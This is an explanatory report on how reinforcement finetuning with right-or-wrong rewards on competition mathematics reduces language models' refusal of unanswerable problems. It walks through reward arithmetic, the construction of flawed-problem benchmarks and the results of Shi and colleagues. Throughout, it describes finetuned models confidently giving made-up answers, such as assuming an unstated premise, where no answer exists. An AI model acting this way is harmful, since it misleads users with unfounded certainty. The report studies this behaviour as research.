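# How much reinforcement learning on mathematics lowers refusal of unanswerable problems

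## What is measured, and why rewarding correct answers could lower refusal

Language models first learn by predicting text. Developers then train many of them further on mathematics problems with known answers. In this stage, usually called reinforcement finetuning, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. This has greatly improved performance on competition mathematics, but it can also make a model less likely to say that a problem has no answer. Researchers test for this side effect by comparing how often a model declines to answer unanswerable problems before and after the training.

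A problem is unanswerable if it has no unique answer as stated. This can happen because a premise is missing, the conditions conflict, or no solution exists. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives an example with a missing premise. One number is erased from a set of consecutive positive integers, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The competition problem it is based on also states that the integers start at 1, so the answer must be 7, erased from the numbers 1 to 69. Without that condition, the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40.

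One model, after ordinary reinforcement finetuning, replied 37. Its only error was to assume, with nothing in the problem to support it, that the board held 18 numbers. The algebra was correct, since erasing 37 from the integers 27 to 44 does leave an average of 35 7/17. The same model, finetuned with some unanswerable problems included, wrote that both the first integer and the count were unknown, and replied "I don't know". It also wrote, wrongly, that infinitely many combinations would fit, but its conclusion holds.

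### Which refusals count

A refusal here is a final reply that declines to give an answer because the problem cannot be answered. The refusal rate is the share of unanswerable problems that a model refuses. The experiments compare the rate at the starting checkpoint, the saved model from which a finetuning run begins, with the rate at the end of the run.

Chatbots decline for other reasons too. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, distinguishes defects in the question, gaps in the model's knowledge or confidence, and conflicts with human values, such as a request for something dangerous. The rest of this report does not cover refusals on safety grounds.

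*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats solvability and difficulty as independent, since a problem can be simple but contradictory, or solvable but beyond the model. Peng, Chen and colleagues train their models to use different labels for unsolvable problems and problems beyond their capacity, whereas Shi and colleagues use the single phrase "I don't know" for both. Whether that reply is correct then depends on whether the problem has an answer. "I don't know" is correct on the edited blackboard problem, but on the original it is a false refusal, meaning a refusal of a problem that has an answer, even if the model could never have found that answer, 7.

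This distinction matters throughout the argument because ordinary finetuning acts on refusals of solvable problems, while the test afterwards counts refusals of unanswerable ones.

### What a correct answer earns

In reinforcement finetuning, the model samples replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. A reward is verifiable if an automatic check can set it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the standard check for mathematics, in which the model must put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compares it with the reference answer. The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, though DeepSeek-AI also rewarded correct formatting. The check ignores the reasoning that led to the answer.

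"I don't know" matches no reference answer, so it receives a reward of 0. The reward rule in Shi and colleagues explicitly gives 0 to both a wrong answer and an unjustified refusal of a solvable problem.

If the model's answer to a given solvable problem would be right with probability $p$, its average reward is $p$ for answering and 0 for refusing. Answering is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, even at one in a hundred, and the two tie at $p = 0$.

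In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the general problem by analogy with school exams, where a blank and a wrong guess both score zero. They prove that under binary grading abstention is never among the best responses, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$ a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a guess with even odds loses 4 points on average. At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, which is the same as binary grading. Kalai and colleagues are mostly concerned with how people score finished models, but the usual reward in mathematics finetuning follows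 the same rule, and training on that reward changes the model directly.

Training can also reward refusals, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did on grade-school mathematics in *Honesty Is a Race*. If a correct answer earns $r$ and "I don't know" earns $b$, a model that is right with probability $p$ should break even when $pr = b$. When it answered a training problem, their small model was right about 70% of the time. No run ended in near-total refusal while $pr$ was above $b$, and every run did once the reward for refusing was large enough. So models respond to this comparison in practice, at least roughly. The ordinary 0/1 reward sets $b$ to zero, so refusing never earns more than answering, however low the model's accuracy.

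### One group of eight replies

How strongly training acts on that incentive depends on the algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are the two relevant here. Both give each reply an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below a baseline. An update raises the probability of the tokens (words and word-pieces) in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. Both algorithms limit how far a single update can move the model, and many runs add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

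They differ in the baseline. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, which makes it expensive. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO to do without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ replies to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

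If a group of eight replies to a solvable problem contains 3 right answers, 4 wrong answers and 1 refusal, the rewards have a mean of 3/8, or 0.375, and a standard deviation of 0.484.

| Reply | Number in group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

Training discourages the refusal and the wrong answers equally, and reinforces the right answers, all of which end in a definite number. Giving every reply except a right answer a reward of −1 instead of 0 would change nothing, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. PPO also scores the refusal and the wrong answers equally, but on a different scale. If its value model predicted 0.375, a right answer would get +0.625 and the other replies −0.375, ignoring how PPO distributes credit over tokens.

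When a group has no right answer, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and GRPO learns nothing from the group, however many of its replies were refusals. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the same happens when all the replies are right. In either case, only the drift penalty, if there is one, still acts. Groups with no right answer can be very common. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run on hard competition mathematics in which 70% of steps showed zero reward and zero loss because the model had failed every attempt. PPO can still update the model on a hopeless problem. If its value model wrongly predicts a little success, every reply gets a slightly negative advantage until the prediction falls to zero.

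GRPO therefore directly discourages refusal on problems that the model sometimes solves, which is where one would most want the model to stop refusing. It does not directly discourage refusal of a problem far beyond the model's ability unless the same group contains a lucky correct guess.

The pressure also depends on how often the model refuses solvable problems to begin with. Bottman and Oblomkov derive an expression for it, in a simplified setting where advantages skip the division by the standard deviation. Adapted to the 0/1 reward, the expected push towards answering on one problem is

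$$(n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,p$$

where $n$ is the group size, $h$ is the probability that the model answers at all, and $p$ is again its accuracy when it does. With the numbers from the table ($n = 8$, $h = 7/8$, $p = 3/7$) the push is about 0.33. If the model refused only one time in a hundred, it would be about 0.03. A starting checkpoint that almost never refuses solvable problems therefore gives the algorithm few refusals to punish, and any large fall in its refusals elsewhere would have to come mainly from other changes in the model.

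The direct effect appears in experiments on factual questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with a reward that scored abstaining the same as answering wrongly. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and without access to retrieved documents, the original model answered 40.1% correctly and 44.5% wrongly, and abstained on about 15%. After training it answered 42.8% correctly and 57.2% wrongly, and never abstained. Wrong answers rose by 12.7 percentage points and correct answers by 2.7. *KARL* (2026) also reports that accuracy improved and abstention vanished on another set of factual questions.

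### From solvable problems to unanswerable ones

Those factual experiments mainly concern gaps in the model's knowledge. They make it plausible that a 0/1 reward would also lower refusal of defective mathematics problems, but neither they nor the expected-reward argument establishes it.

However, most mathematics finetuning is solvable-only training, in which every problem has an answer. The reward never scores a reply to an unanswerable problem, so it cannot penalize refusing one. The theorem from Kalai and colleagues doesn't cover unanswerable problems either, because their definition of a binary grader requires at least one response to score 1, and an unanswerable problem has no such response. If an unanswerable problem did get into the training set without a reference answer, every reply to it would score 0, and GRPO would not favor any reply over another.

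Training only on solvable problems gives the same reward to two models that answer every solvable problem with equal accuracy, even if one also answers every unanswerable problem and the other refuses them all. The reward therefore doesn't favour the model that never refuses. If finetuning tends to produce that model, the reason must be how the learned behaviour generalises.

Rewarding correct answers could plausibly lower refusal of unanswerable problems too. In the outcome-based version of GRPO that Shao and colleagues describe, every token in a reply gets the same advantage. The −0.77 in the example therefore applies to the closing "I don't know" and to any earlier sentence expressing doubt that the problem gave enough information. If the model would use similar sentences on a problem with a missing premise, they may become rarer there as well. Meanwhile, the right answers reinforce the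 habit of continuing until there is a number to put in the box. This mechanism is a conjecture that the arithmetic of a single group cannot confirm.

Rewarding correct answers could also raise refusal. DeepSeek-AI reports that its model wrote longer solutions as training went on, checking its work more and exploring more alternatives. A model that checks its work more thoroughly might be better at catching a contradiction, or at noticing that two different answers both fit the blackboard problem. The net effect has to be measured, and it may differ between models. Shi and colleagues found that refusal rates fell by more than 80% in some cases, while other experimenters have seen refusal rise after training on only solvable problems.

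## Building problems that cannot be answered, and checking that they cannot

A refusal rate is meaningful only if the problems have no answer. If one is answerable, a model that solves it correctly is counted as failing to refuse. Most of the test sets take ordinary problems with known answers and make them unanswerable, by hand, with a program or by prompting another language model. These methods differ in how certain it is that the changed problems are unanswerable, and in how easily a reader can spot the change.

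Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define the simplest case. Let $P$ be the premises of a problem, $Q$ its question, and $\mathcal{F}(P,Q)$ the set of answers to $Q$ that follow logically from $P$. Removing a premise $P_i$ creates a missing-premise problem if and only if

$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\},\,Q)| \neq 1$$

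The original problem must have exactly one answer, and the spoiled version must not. An answer counts only if the premises rule out every other. If the premises of the spoiled version allow both 7 and 37, that version has no answer.

### The blackboard problem in full

Confirming that a premise was essential can take considerable work. In the blackboard problem from Shi and colleagues, someone erases one number from a list of consecutive positive integers, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17, or 602/17. The edited version no longer says that the list begins with 1.

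Suppose there were $n$ integers, starting from $a$. The $n-1$ that remain add up to $(n-1) \times 602/17$, which must be a whole number. Since 602 and 17 have no common factor, $n-1$ must be a multiple of 17, so $n$ is 18, 35, 52, 69, 86 and so on.

The average also limits $a$. Erasing the largest number leaves an average of $a + (n-2)/2$, and erasing the smallest leaves $a + n/2$, so 602/17 must lie between these values. They are 1 apart, which leaves one possible $a$ for each $n$. The erased number is then the sum of all the integers minus the sum of those that remain.

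| $n$ | Integers on the board | Sum of all | Sum of the rest | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27 to 44 | 639 | 602 | 37 |
| 35 | 18 to 52 | 1,225 | 1,204 | 21 |
| 52 | 10 to 61 | 1,846 | 1,806 | 40 |
| 69 | 1 to 69 | 2,415 | 2,408 | 7 |

A list of 86 integers would have to start at −7, and longer lists would start even lower, so these four cases are the only ones. The condition "beginning with 1" picks out the last row. Without it, the problem gives no basis for choosing among the four rows.

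The ordinarily finetuned model answered 37, which is the first row, so substituting it back would not have exposed the mistake. The model trained with unanswerable problems claimed there were infinitely many combinations, which would be true only if the integers could be negative. Its reply still gets full credit on a test that checks for "I don't know". Some tests are stricter, such as SOOHAK, a newer benchmark described in The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, which gives credit on a flawed problem only if the model names the flaw.

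A deletion can fail to make a problem unanswerable. In the original version of the same problem, the word "positive" is redundant because the list starts at 1. Deleting that word instead would leave a problem that looks damaged but still has the answer 7.

### Deleting premises

Fan and colleagues dealt with this risk by having people check the results. They took problems with two or three numerical conditions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, deleted one condition at random, and filtered out problems that were still solvable, leaving 582. In one, Kyle buys a book for $19.50 and the question is what it originally cost, with no mention of the discount.

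Random deletion was harder to apply to competition mathematics. Fan and colleagues read all 500 problems in MATH-500, a standard competition set. They picked 58 suitable problems and removed a necessary premise from each by hand. They also built two easier sets, which have no solvable originals. One has 300 items that join the story of one elementary problem to the question from another, and the other has 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as $\ln(a+b)$.

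*TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) generates problems from scratch so that the deletion is certain to matter. Each problem is a tree. The root stands for what is known outright, every other node is the price of a food item, and each link is a sentence that states one price or relates two. In the paper's example, a burger costs $14. Three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, so an egg costs $8. A BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three eggs, so it costs $11. The problem also includes a sentence about pies that isn't needed for the solution.

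To make the problem unanswerable, the program cuts a link on the path from the root to the price in question. Here it removes the sentence relating eggs to burgers. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so no other sentence can supply the missing connection. All that remains is one equation in two unknowns:

$$\text{sandwich} = 3 \times \text{egg} - 13$$

The coefficients are never zero, so a different egg price always gives a different sandwich price. The generator restricts prices to whole dollars from 5 to 15, a rule that does not appear in the problem. Even a solver who guessed that rule could not tell whether the sandwich costs 5, 8, 11 or 14 dollars.

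This is the most reliable of the methods, and it can generate any number of new problems, so a model cannot have memorised them. Ouyang can also set the length of the chain of reasoning and the distance between the cut and the question. But the problems are narrow. Each is a chain of linear price comparisons in template sentences, so results on them are weak evidence of whether a model would notice a gap in an olympiad problem.

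GSM8K-Abstain goes to the other extreme. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made it for *AbstentionBench* by using a text-matching rule to find GSM8K problems with some context before the final question. They kept each original and added a copy with all the context removed. A problem about a runner's weekly sprints, for example, would become only "How many total meters does he run a week?", which almost anyone would recognize as unanswerable. But a copy might still be answerable if the final sentence contains its own numbers, for example in an "if" clause.

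Questions with obvious gaps can make before-and-after comparisons misleading. A model could keep refusing them while losing the ability to notice one missing condition among five. GSM8K-Abstain would then show little change, even though the model refused fewer of the harder questions.

### Planting contradictions

Other sets add something false instead of removing something. For the mathematics part of UnsolvableQA, Peng and colleagues started with problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. A reasoning model from DeepSeek first had to solve the problem correctly and write out its steps. It then planned a contradiction, either a new condition that conflicts with the others or a changed step that violates a mathematical axiom. Finally, a model worked backwards from the altered solution to write a new problem in the style of the original.

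Peng and colleagues checked the problems in two stages. DeepSeek-R1 first looked for a contradiction unaided. If it found none, it was given the planned contradiction and judged the problem again. Keeping only the contradictions that a model finds unaided would fill the set with easy ones. But a model that has been told where the contradiction is supposed to be may agree too readily, so they also checked the final test set by hand.

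That test set has 899 problems, but only 107 are competition mathematics. The other 792 are logic puzzles, such as mazes and number games, where a program can determine whether a puzzle is solvable by exhaustive search or with a solver. Of the competition problems, 47 are unsolvable, so a change in one reply moves the refusal rate on them by about 2 percentage points.

*ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used both deletion and contradiction, and reports how many items each check removed. The starting set was 313 solvable problems: 30 from the AIME, 83 from the AMC (an easier competition in the same series), 100 from MATH and 100 from a college-level set called Minerva. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted up to three necessary conditions from each problem. For each condition, DeepSeek-R1 wrote one version of the problem that omitted it and one that contradicted it, producing 1,706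 rewrites in total.

GPT-4o then checked that only one condition had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 checked that the result was unsolvable. Human experts accepted 1,102 (80.14%) of the 1,375 problems that passed both checks, made up of 537 deletions and 565 contradictions. They rejected about a fifth, which is a reason for caution about any set that only models have checked.

The experts counted a problem as solvable if an edit made the maximum of some quantity infinite, because "infinity" answers it, but as unsolvable if it asked for the largest real number. They also rejected rewrites that removed so much that no proper mathematical problem remained, a rule that would probably exclude much of GSM8K-Abstain. They marked 632 of the accepted items as needing step-by-step reasoning to see the flaw.

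However, the experts did not have to solve the problems. They judged each one using the original answer and a model's written explanation of the flaw. This saves them work, but a wrong explanation could persuade them. For the blackboard problem, the false argument that "infinitely many combinations fit" would have led an expert to the right label, but a similar argument could lead to a wrong label on another problem.

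### Rewriting by people and by language models

The main human-written set is UMWP, short for Unanswerable Math Word Problem, which Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*. Two annotators edited problems from four collections of school mathematics. Three volunteers then judged each result, and an item got in only if all three called it unanswerable. The set has 2,600 unanswerable problems and as many answerable ones. The unanswerable ones fall into five categories:

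| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Key information missing | 32% | Two players' scores depend on a third player's, which the problem omits |
| Ambiguous key information | 49% | Jack received "some" emails in the morning, and the question needs the number |
| Unrealistic conditions | 11% | How many triangles of zero height and width fit in a square |
| Unrelated object | 4% | Joshua buys and sells oranges, and the question asks for the profit on each apple |
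| Question missing | 5% | A story about a baker's cakes ends with "How many?" |

Some of these labels depend on reading the problem very literally. Joshua pays $12.50 for 25 oranges and sells each for 60 cents. A reader who takes "apple" in the question for a slip would answer 10 cents, and many teachers would accept that. A reader might also answer "infinitely many" to the problem about zero-sized triangles. When five other volunteers tried a sample of 200 problems, their average F1 score, which combines missed unanswerable problems with false alarms, was 93.16%. Careful people sometimes disagree with the labels, so a perfect score is probably not a sensible target for a model.

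Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) applies almost the same five criteria to much harder problems. Shi and colleagues call them key information deletion, ambiguous key information, unrealistic conditions, unrelated objects and question deletion. The original problems come from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems, mostly from competitions. o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrote them. Its prompt explained the criteria with examples and instructed it to try solving each rewrite, then edit again if it succeeded. The model could choose whichever criterion suited the problem, or decline to rewrite it. The prompt also warned against words such as "unspecified" or "missing", which would reveal the flaw.

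Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) had already run into that last difficulty in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*. They used GPT-4 to introduce flaws into 150 GSM8K problems but found many of the flaws too obvious, with phrases like "-3 people", so they edited the problems by hand.

To check SUM, two of its authors reviewed 300 random samples from o3-mini and 300 from GPT-4o. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, against 66.78% for GPT-4o, which often left a problem answerable or broke it in a trivial way. Neither percentage matches a whole number of items out of 300, but 86.93% is 246 out of 283, and the verified test set has 246 items. That set may well be the o3-mini rewrites that passed this review, and the missing 17 may be problems that o3-mini declined.

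The reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If each had approved about 87% of the items, that kappa would mean they disagreed on roughly one in nine. They settled disagreements by discussion. Both had relevant expertise, so the moderate agreement mostly suggests that these judgments are hard.

One of the unanswerable problems that Shi and colleagues give as an example may be answerable. The original problem is to find the angle between a clock's hands at 2:15. The rewritten version states that the hands form an angle at 2:15, followed by the question "What is the previous angle?" Shi and colleagues class this as an unrelated object, but "previous" could mean the angle just mentioned, in which case the answer is still 22.5 degrees.

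### How mislabelled items change the result

Suppose a share $m$ of the supposedly unanswerable items do have answers. If a model refuses a share $R_u$ of the truly unanswerable items and a share $R_s$ of the mislabelled ones, the measured refusal rate is

$$R = (1-m)\,R_u + m\,R_s$$

If a fraction $m$ of the rewritten problems are still answerable, a perfect model refuses only the unanswerable ones and scores $1-m$. Its score on unfiltered rewrites could be as low as 86.93% for those from o3-mini and 66.78% for those from GPT-4o, if every rejected rewrite was in fact answerable.

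Mislabelled items can also make refusal of unanswerable problems appear to fall when it has not. For example, a model might refuse 30% of both the mislabelled and the truly unanswerable items before training. Training then improves its mathematics enough to solve every mislabelled item, but it still refuses 30% of the truly unanswerable ones. If 13.07% of items are mislabelled, the measured refusal rate falls from 30% to about 26%. If 33.22% are mislabelled, it falls to about 20%, a relative drop of a third.

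If the model never refused the mislabelled items, they lower the measured refusal rates before and after training by the same factor. The measured relative drop is then correct, but the absolute drop is too small.

An error rate like o3-mini's is therefore unlikely to explain relative drops of more than 80%, unless the model's original refusals were heavily concentrated on the mislabelled items. But label errors could easily explain a change of a few points on a set that nobody has checked by hand.

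### Why the solvable originals are needed

The test also needs solvable problems, because refusal rates on unanswerable problems alone are ambiguous even if every label is correct. Suppose two models both go from refusing 40% of unanswerable problems to refusing 5%. The first also refused 38% of solvable problems before training and refuses 3% afterwards, while the second refused 3% throughout. The first could barely distinguish the two kinds before training, and has mostly lost a general tendency to refuse. Only the second has lost much of value, because it could distinguish them at least some of the time and now rarely refuses the unanswerable ones.

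The first pattern is plausible here because the usual 0/1 reward directly discourages refusals of solvable problems. The ambiguity also arises when refusal goes up. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) translated ReliableMath into French and Greek and tested versions of Meta's Llama adapted to each language. When the prompt allowed the models to call a problem unsolvable, the adapted versions refused more unsolvable problems in the language they were adapted to, but their refusals of solvable problems rose sharply too. Without the 313 solvable problems, the increase in refusals of unsolvable ones would have looked like better detection.

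Any set of solvable problems would reveal a general habit of refusing, but matched originals are better because they keep the topic, wording and difficulty nearly constant. They also help explain why a model fails on an edited problem. A model that cannot solve the original blackboard problem, whose answer is 7, may never get far enough to notice that the edited version lacks a starting number. If a model answers 7 to the edited version, it may be recalling a published solution, which is a real risk with competition problems.

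Variants of the same problem are not independent tests, though. ReliableMath has about 3.5 unsolvable variants for each solvable problem, so a model that misreads one original can fail several items. The 1,102 items therefore estimate the refusal rate less precisely than 1,102 unrelated problems would, and the error bar on that rate should be calculated with the variants of each original grouped together.

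## Four models tested before and after training on competition mathematics

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of training only on solvable problems. They measured how often four open models refused unanswerable problems before and after training each model for 200 steps on competition mathematics. They report that refusal fell for every model on every test set. After training, three of the models refused about 1% or less of the unanswerable mathematics problems, and the fourth refused 8% of the easier ones and 2% of the harder ones.

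### The models and the training

Three of the four starting checkpoints are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and the fourth is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are base models, trained mostly to predict text, with little or no training in following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Llama model were also trained to follow instructions.

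The training problems came from DeepScaleR, the competition collection that also supplied the original problems for SUM. Shi and colleagues set aside 300 of its 40,307 problems and trained on the other 40,007. Each step used 1,024 problems, with one sampled reply to each, so a run of 200 steps produced 204,800 replies, about five per training problem.

The 300 problems held out of training may be the originals of the SUM test items, since the researchers also reviewed 300 of o3-mini's rewrites. If the originals were instead in the training set, a model could have learned their answers over five training passes and then repeated them on the edited versions.

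The solvable-only runs used the usual 0/1 reward, so a refusal earned no more than a wrong answer. The reward also included a drift penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, so it probably restrained the models very little.

Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, so refusals could easily occur during training. If a model initially refused 5% of solvable problems, the first training step would contain about 50 refusals, each receiving a reward of 0.

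Shi and colleagues trained the models with PPO. With their settings, and leaving aside the drift penalty, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction just before that token. Suppose the value model predicts a 40% chance of success partway through a solution, and the model being trained then starts to write "I don't know". The first word of the refusal gets an advantage of about −0.4. The prediction should then drop to about 0, so the remaining words get advantages close to 0. Tokens before the refusal get negative advantages too, but successful replies that begin the same way offset them. Training therefore mainly discourages the switch from solving to refusing.

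### Refusal and accuracy after 200 steps

Shi and colleagues tested refusal on 600 school-level UMWP problems and on the 246 verified SUM problems, most of which are harder. They also used SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, to see whether the change extended beyond mathematics. A reply counted as a refusal only if the final box contained exactly "I don't know."

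The paper describes choosing the 600 UMWP problems from the full collection of 5,200, half of which have answers. However, the paper's version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with some unanswerable problems, refused 85% of the 600 while still solving 85% of GSM8K. That would be very unlikely if half of the 600 had answers, so the sample must be mostly unanswerable.

| Measure | Items | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
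|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal before, UMWP | 600 | chart only | 0.30 | chart only | chart only |
| Refusal before, average of three sets | | 0–0.2 | 0–0.2 | 0–0.2 | 0–0.2 |
| Refusal after, UMWP | 600 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal after, SUM | 246 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal after, SelfAware | 1,032 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Refusal after, average of three sets | | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
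| Accuracy after, GSM8K | 1,320 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy after, MATH-500 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy after, OlympiadBench | 674 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy after, Minerva | 272 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy after, AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.15 |

"Chart only" marks rates that Shi and colleagues plotted as bars without printing the numbers. The range of 0 to 0.2 is where they say the models' learning curves begin. The averages after training are simple means of the three rates above them.

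The best-documented fall is in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, which dropped from 0.30 to 0.08, or from about 180 refusals to 48. A different choice of 600 problems could shift that difference by about 4 percentage points either way, far too little to explain a fall of 22 points. After training, the Llama model refused at most three of the 600 UMWP problems and at most one of the 246 SUM problems.

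High accuracy cannot explain these low rates. The trained Llama model almost never replied "I don't know" to the SUM problems, even though it failed on most hard problems that do have answers, solving only 11% of the OlympiadBench problems and 15% of the AMC ones.

The pattern is less uniform outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refused none or almost none of the unanswerable mathematics problems after training, but still refused 16% of the SelfAware questions. It may have learned to produce a number whenever a prompt looks like mathematics, and to do so less reliably on other prompts. The two 7B Qwen models show no such gap between UMWP and SelfAware.

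### The fall of "more than 80%"

Shi and colleagues write in the abstract that ordinary finetuning "could reduce model refusal rates by more than 80%". They kept that sentence in the version published in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language processing conference. That version lists Song as first author.

The 80% must be a relative drop, because a fall of 80 percentage points would need a starting rate of at least 0.80 on one of the test sets. The average over the three sets would then be at least 0.27, which is above the starting range Shi and colleagues describe.

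The one pair of rates that they print in full falls short of 80%:

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.08}{0.30} \approx 73\%$$

A relative drop exceeds 80% only if the starting rate was more than five times the final rate. Qwen2.5-7B ended at 0.01 on SUM, so a starting rate just above 0.05 would be enough, which means a fall from about 13 refusals in 246 problems to two or three. For the models that ended at 0.00, almost any measurable starting rate would be enough. The claim can therefore be true of several models even if their refusal rates fell by only a few percentage points.

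If the starting range is accurate, refusal rates cannot have fallen by more than 80% in every case. For a drop that large on SelfAware, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which ended at 0.16, would have needed to start above 0.80. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 0.30 on UMWP and averaged at most 0.2 overall, so it can have started no higher than 0.30 on SelfAware. It ended at 0.09 there, a relative drop of at most 70%.

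Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to refuse 70% of the UMWP problems before finetuning and 92% afterwards. Averaged over the three test sets, each of the four models failed to refuse at least 80% of the questions before finetuning. Finetuning removed most of a fairly weak tendency to refuse, and most of the failures would have occurred even without finetuning.

### Conflicting figures for the solvable-only runs

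Shi and colleagues also trained each model on mixtures containing 1%, 10%, 30% and 50% unanswerable problems, and used the run trained only on solvable problems as the 0% case. They report higher refusal rates for the 0% runs in their discussion of these mixtures than in their main results.

| Starting checkpoint | Average from the main results | Rate described for the 0% and 1% mixtures |
|---|---|---|
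| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | below 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.06 | about 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.05 | about 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | about 0.2 to 0.25 |

The figure for Qwen2.5-7B could fit, since 0.01 is below 0.2, but the others do not. The conflict is most serious for Llama, whose average refusal rate started at 0.2 or lower. If the rate was 0.2 to 0.25 after training, it did not fall.

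A different way of averaging probably doesn't explain the mismatch. For the 10% mixture, the means from the main results are 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, close to the described values of 0.8 and about 0.15. Accuracy for the 0% runs also agrees to within about 0.03. The mismatch seems limited to refusal in the runs with little or no unanswerable data.

The discussion combines the 0% and 1% runs, so its figures may mostly reflect the 1% runs, or they may describe the start of the curves. The main results are probably more reliable, since the accompanying text also gives final rates near 0.01 and mostly below 0.1. But they contain errors too; for example, in the runs with 10% unanswerable data, a rise from 0.16 to 0.35 is listed as +0.15 instead of +0.19. Checking the training logs would resolve the discrepancy.

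### What the comparison isolates

The design is strong because it compares each model with itself. Both measurements use the same test questions and scoring rule, and only the finetuning run happens between them. A comparison between two companies' released models would mix the effect of finetuning with differences in data, size and earlier training. Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones raised refusal in three of the four models, so PPO doesn't inevitably remove refusal, and its effect depends on the content of the training.

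The result is consistent with the incentive argument but does not confirm it, because the solvable-only run could have lowered refusal in several ways. Refusals earned no reward, but the models also made five passes through problems that always had an answer, and practised putting a number in a box. A control run could have used the same problems with a neutral reward for refusing, or trained the models to imitate correct solutions without reinforcement.

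Shi and colleagues also give no false refusal rates. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 90% of GSM8K problems correctly, so it refused at most 10% of these easy, solvable problems. The main results don't give its accuracy on such problems before training, so the fall in its refusals on UMWP could reflect the loss of a general habit of refusing or of some ability to pick out defective problems.

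The results from the two base models are harder to interpret than those from the two instruction-tuned models. A base model may not follow the answer format. If it writes that a problem "cannot be determined", or omits the box, the scoring rule does not count the response as a refusal. This would make the starting refusal rate too low and hide part of any fall. A base model may also simply copy "I don't know" from the instruction, which would make the starting rate too high. Part of the measured fall would then reflect less copying.

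The models' starting refusal rates depend heavily on the test procedure. Wizwand's *Question Answering with Abstention on SELFAWARE*, a 2026 leaderboard, lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as refusing 71.2% of unanswerable questions, while the figures from Shi and colleagues imply a rate of at most 30% for the same model on SelfAware. A different prompt, or a scorer that accepts other wordings, could account for a gap that large. The gap is wider than the fall on UMWP that the experiment was designed to measure. Using the same procedure before and after training prevents a change of test from causing a false fall, but the 0.30 figure still depends on that procedure.

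### One run per condition

Each result appears to come from a single training run. In the checklist submitted with the published paper, Shi and colleagues said that they report error bars or similar statistics and make clear whether a number comes from one run. They cited the results section, but its text gives neither error bars nor the number of training runs. The eight repetitions they mention for AMC 2023 are repeated tests of a model, done because that set has only 40 problems.

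The compute required may be part of the reason the runs were not repeated. A run took about 70 GPU-hours for the 1.5B model and 150 for each larger one, so training all four models on five mixtures each took about 2,600 GPU-hours. Repeating just the four solvable-only runs would have added about 520.
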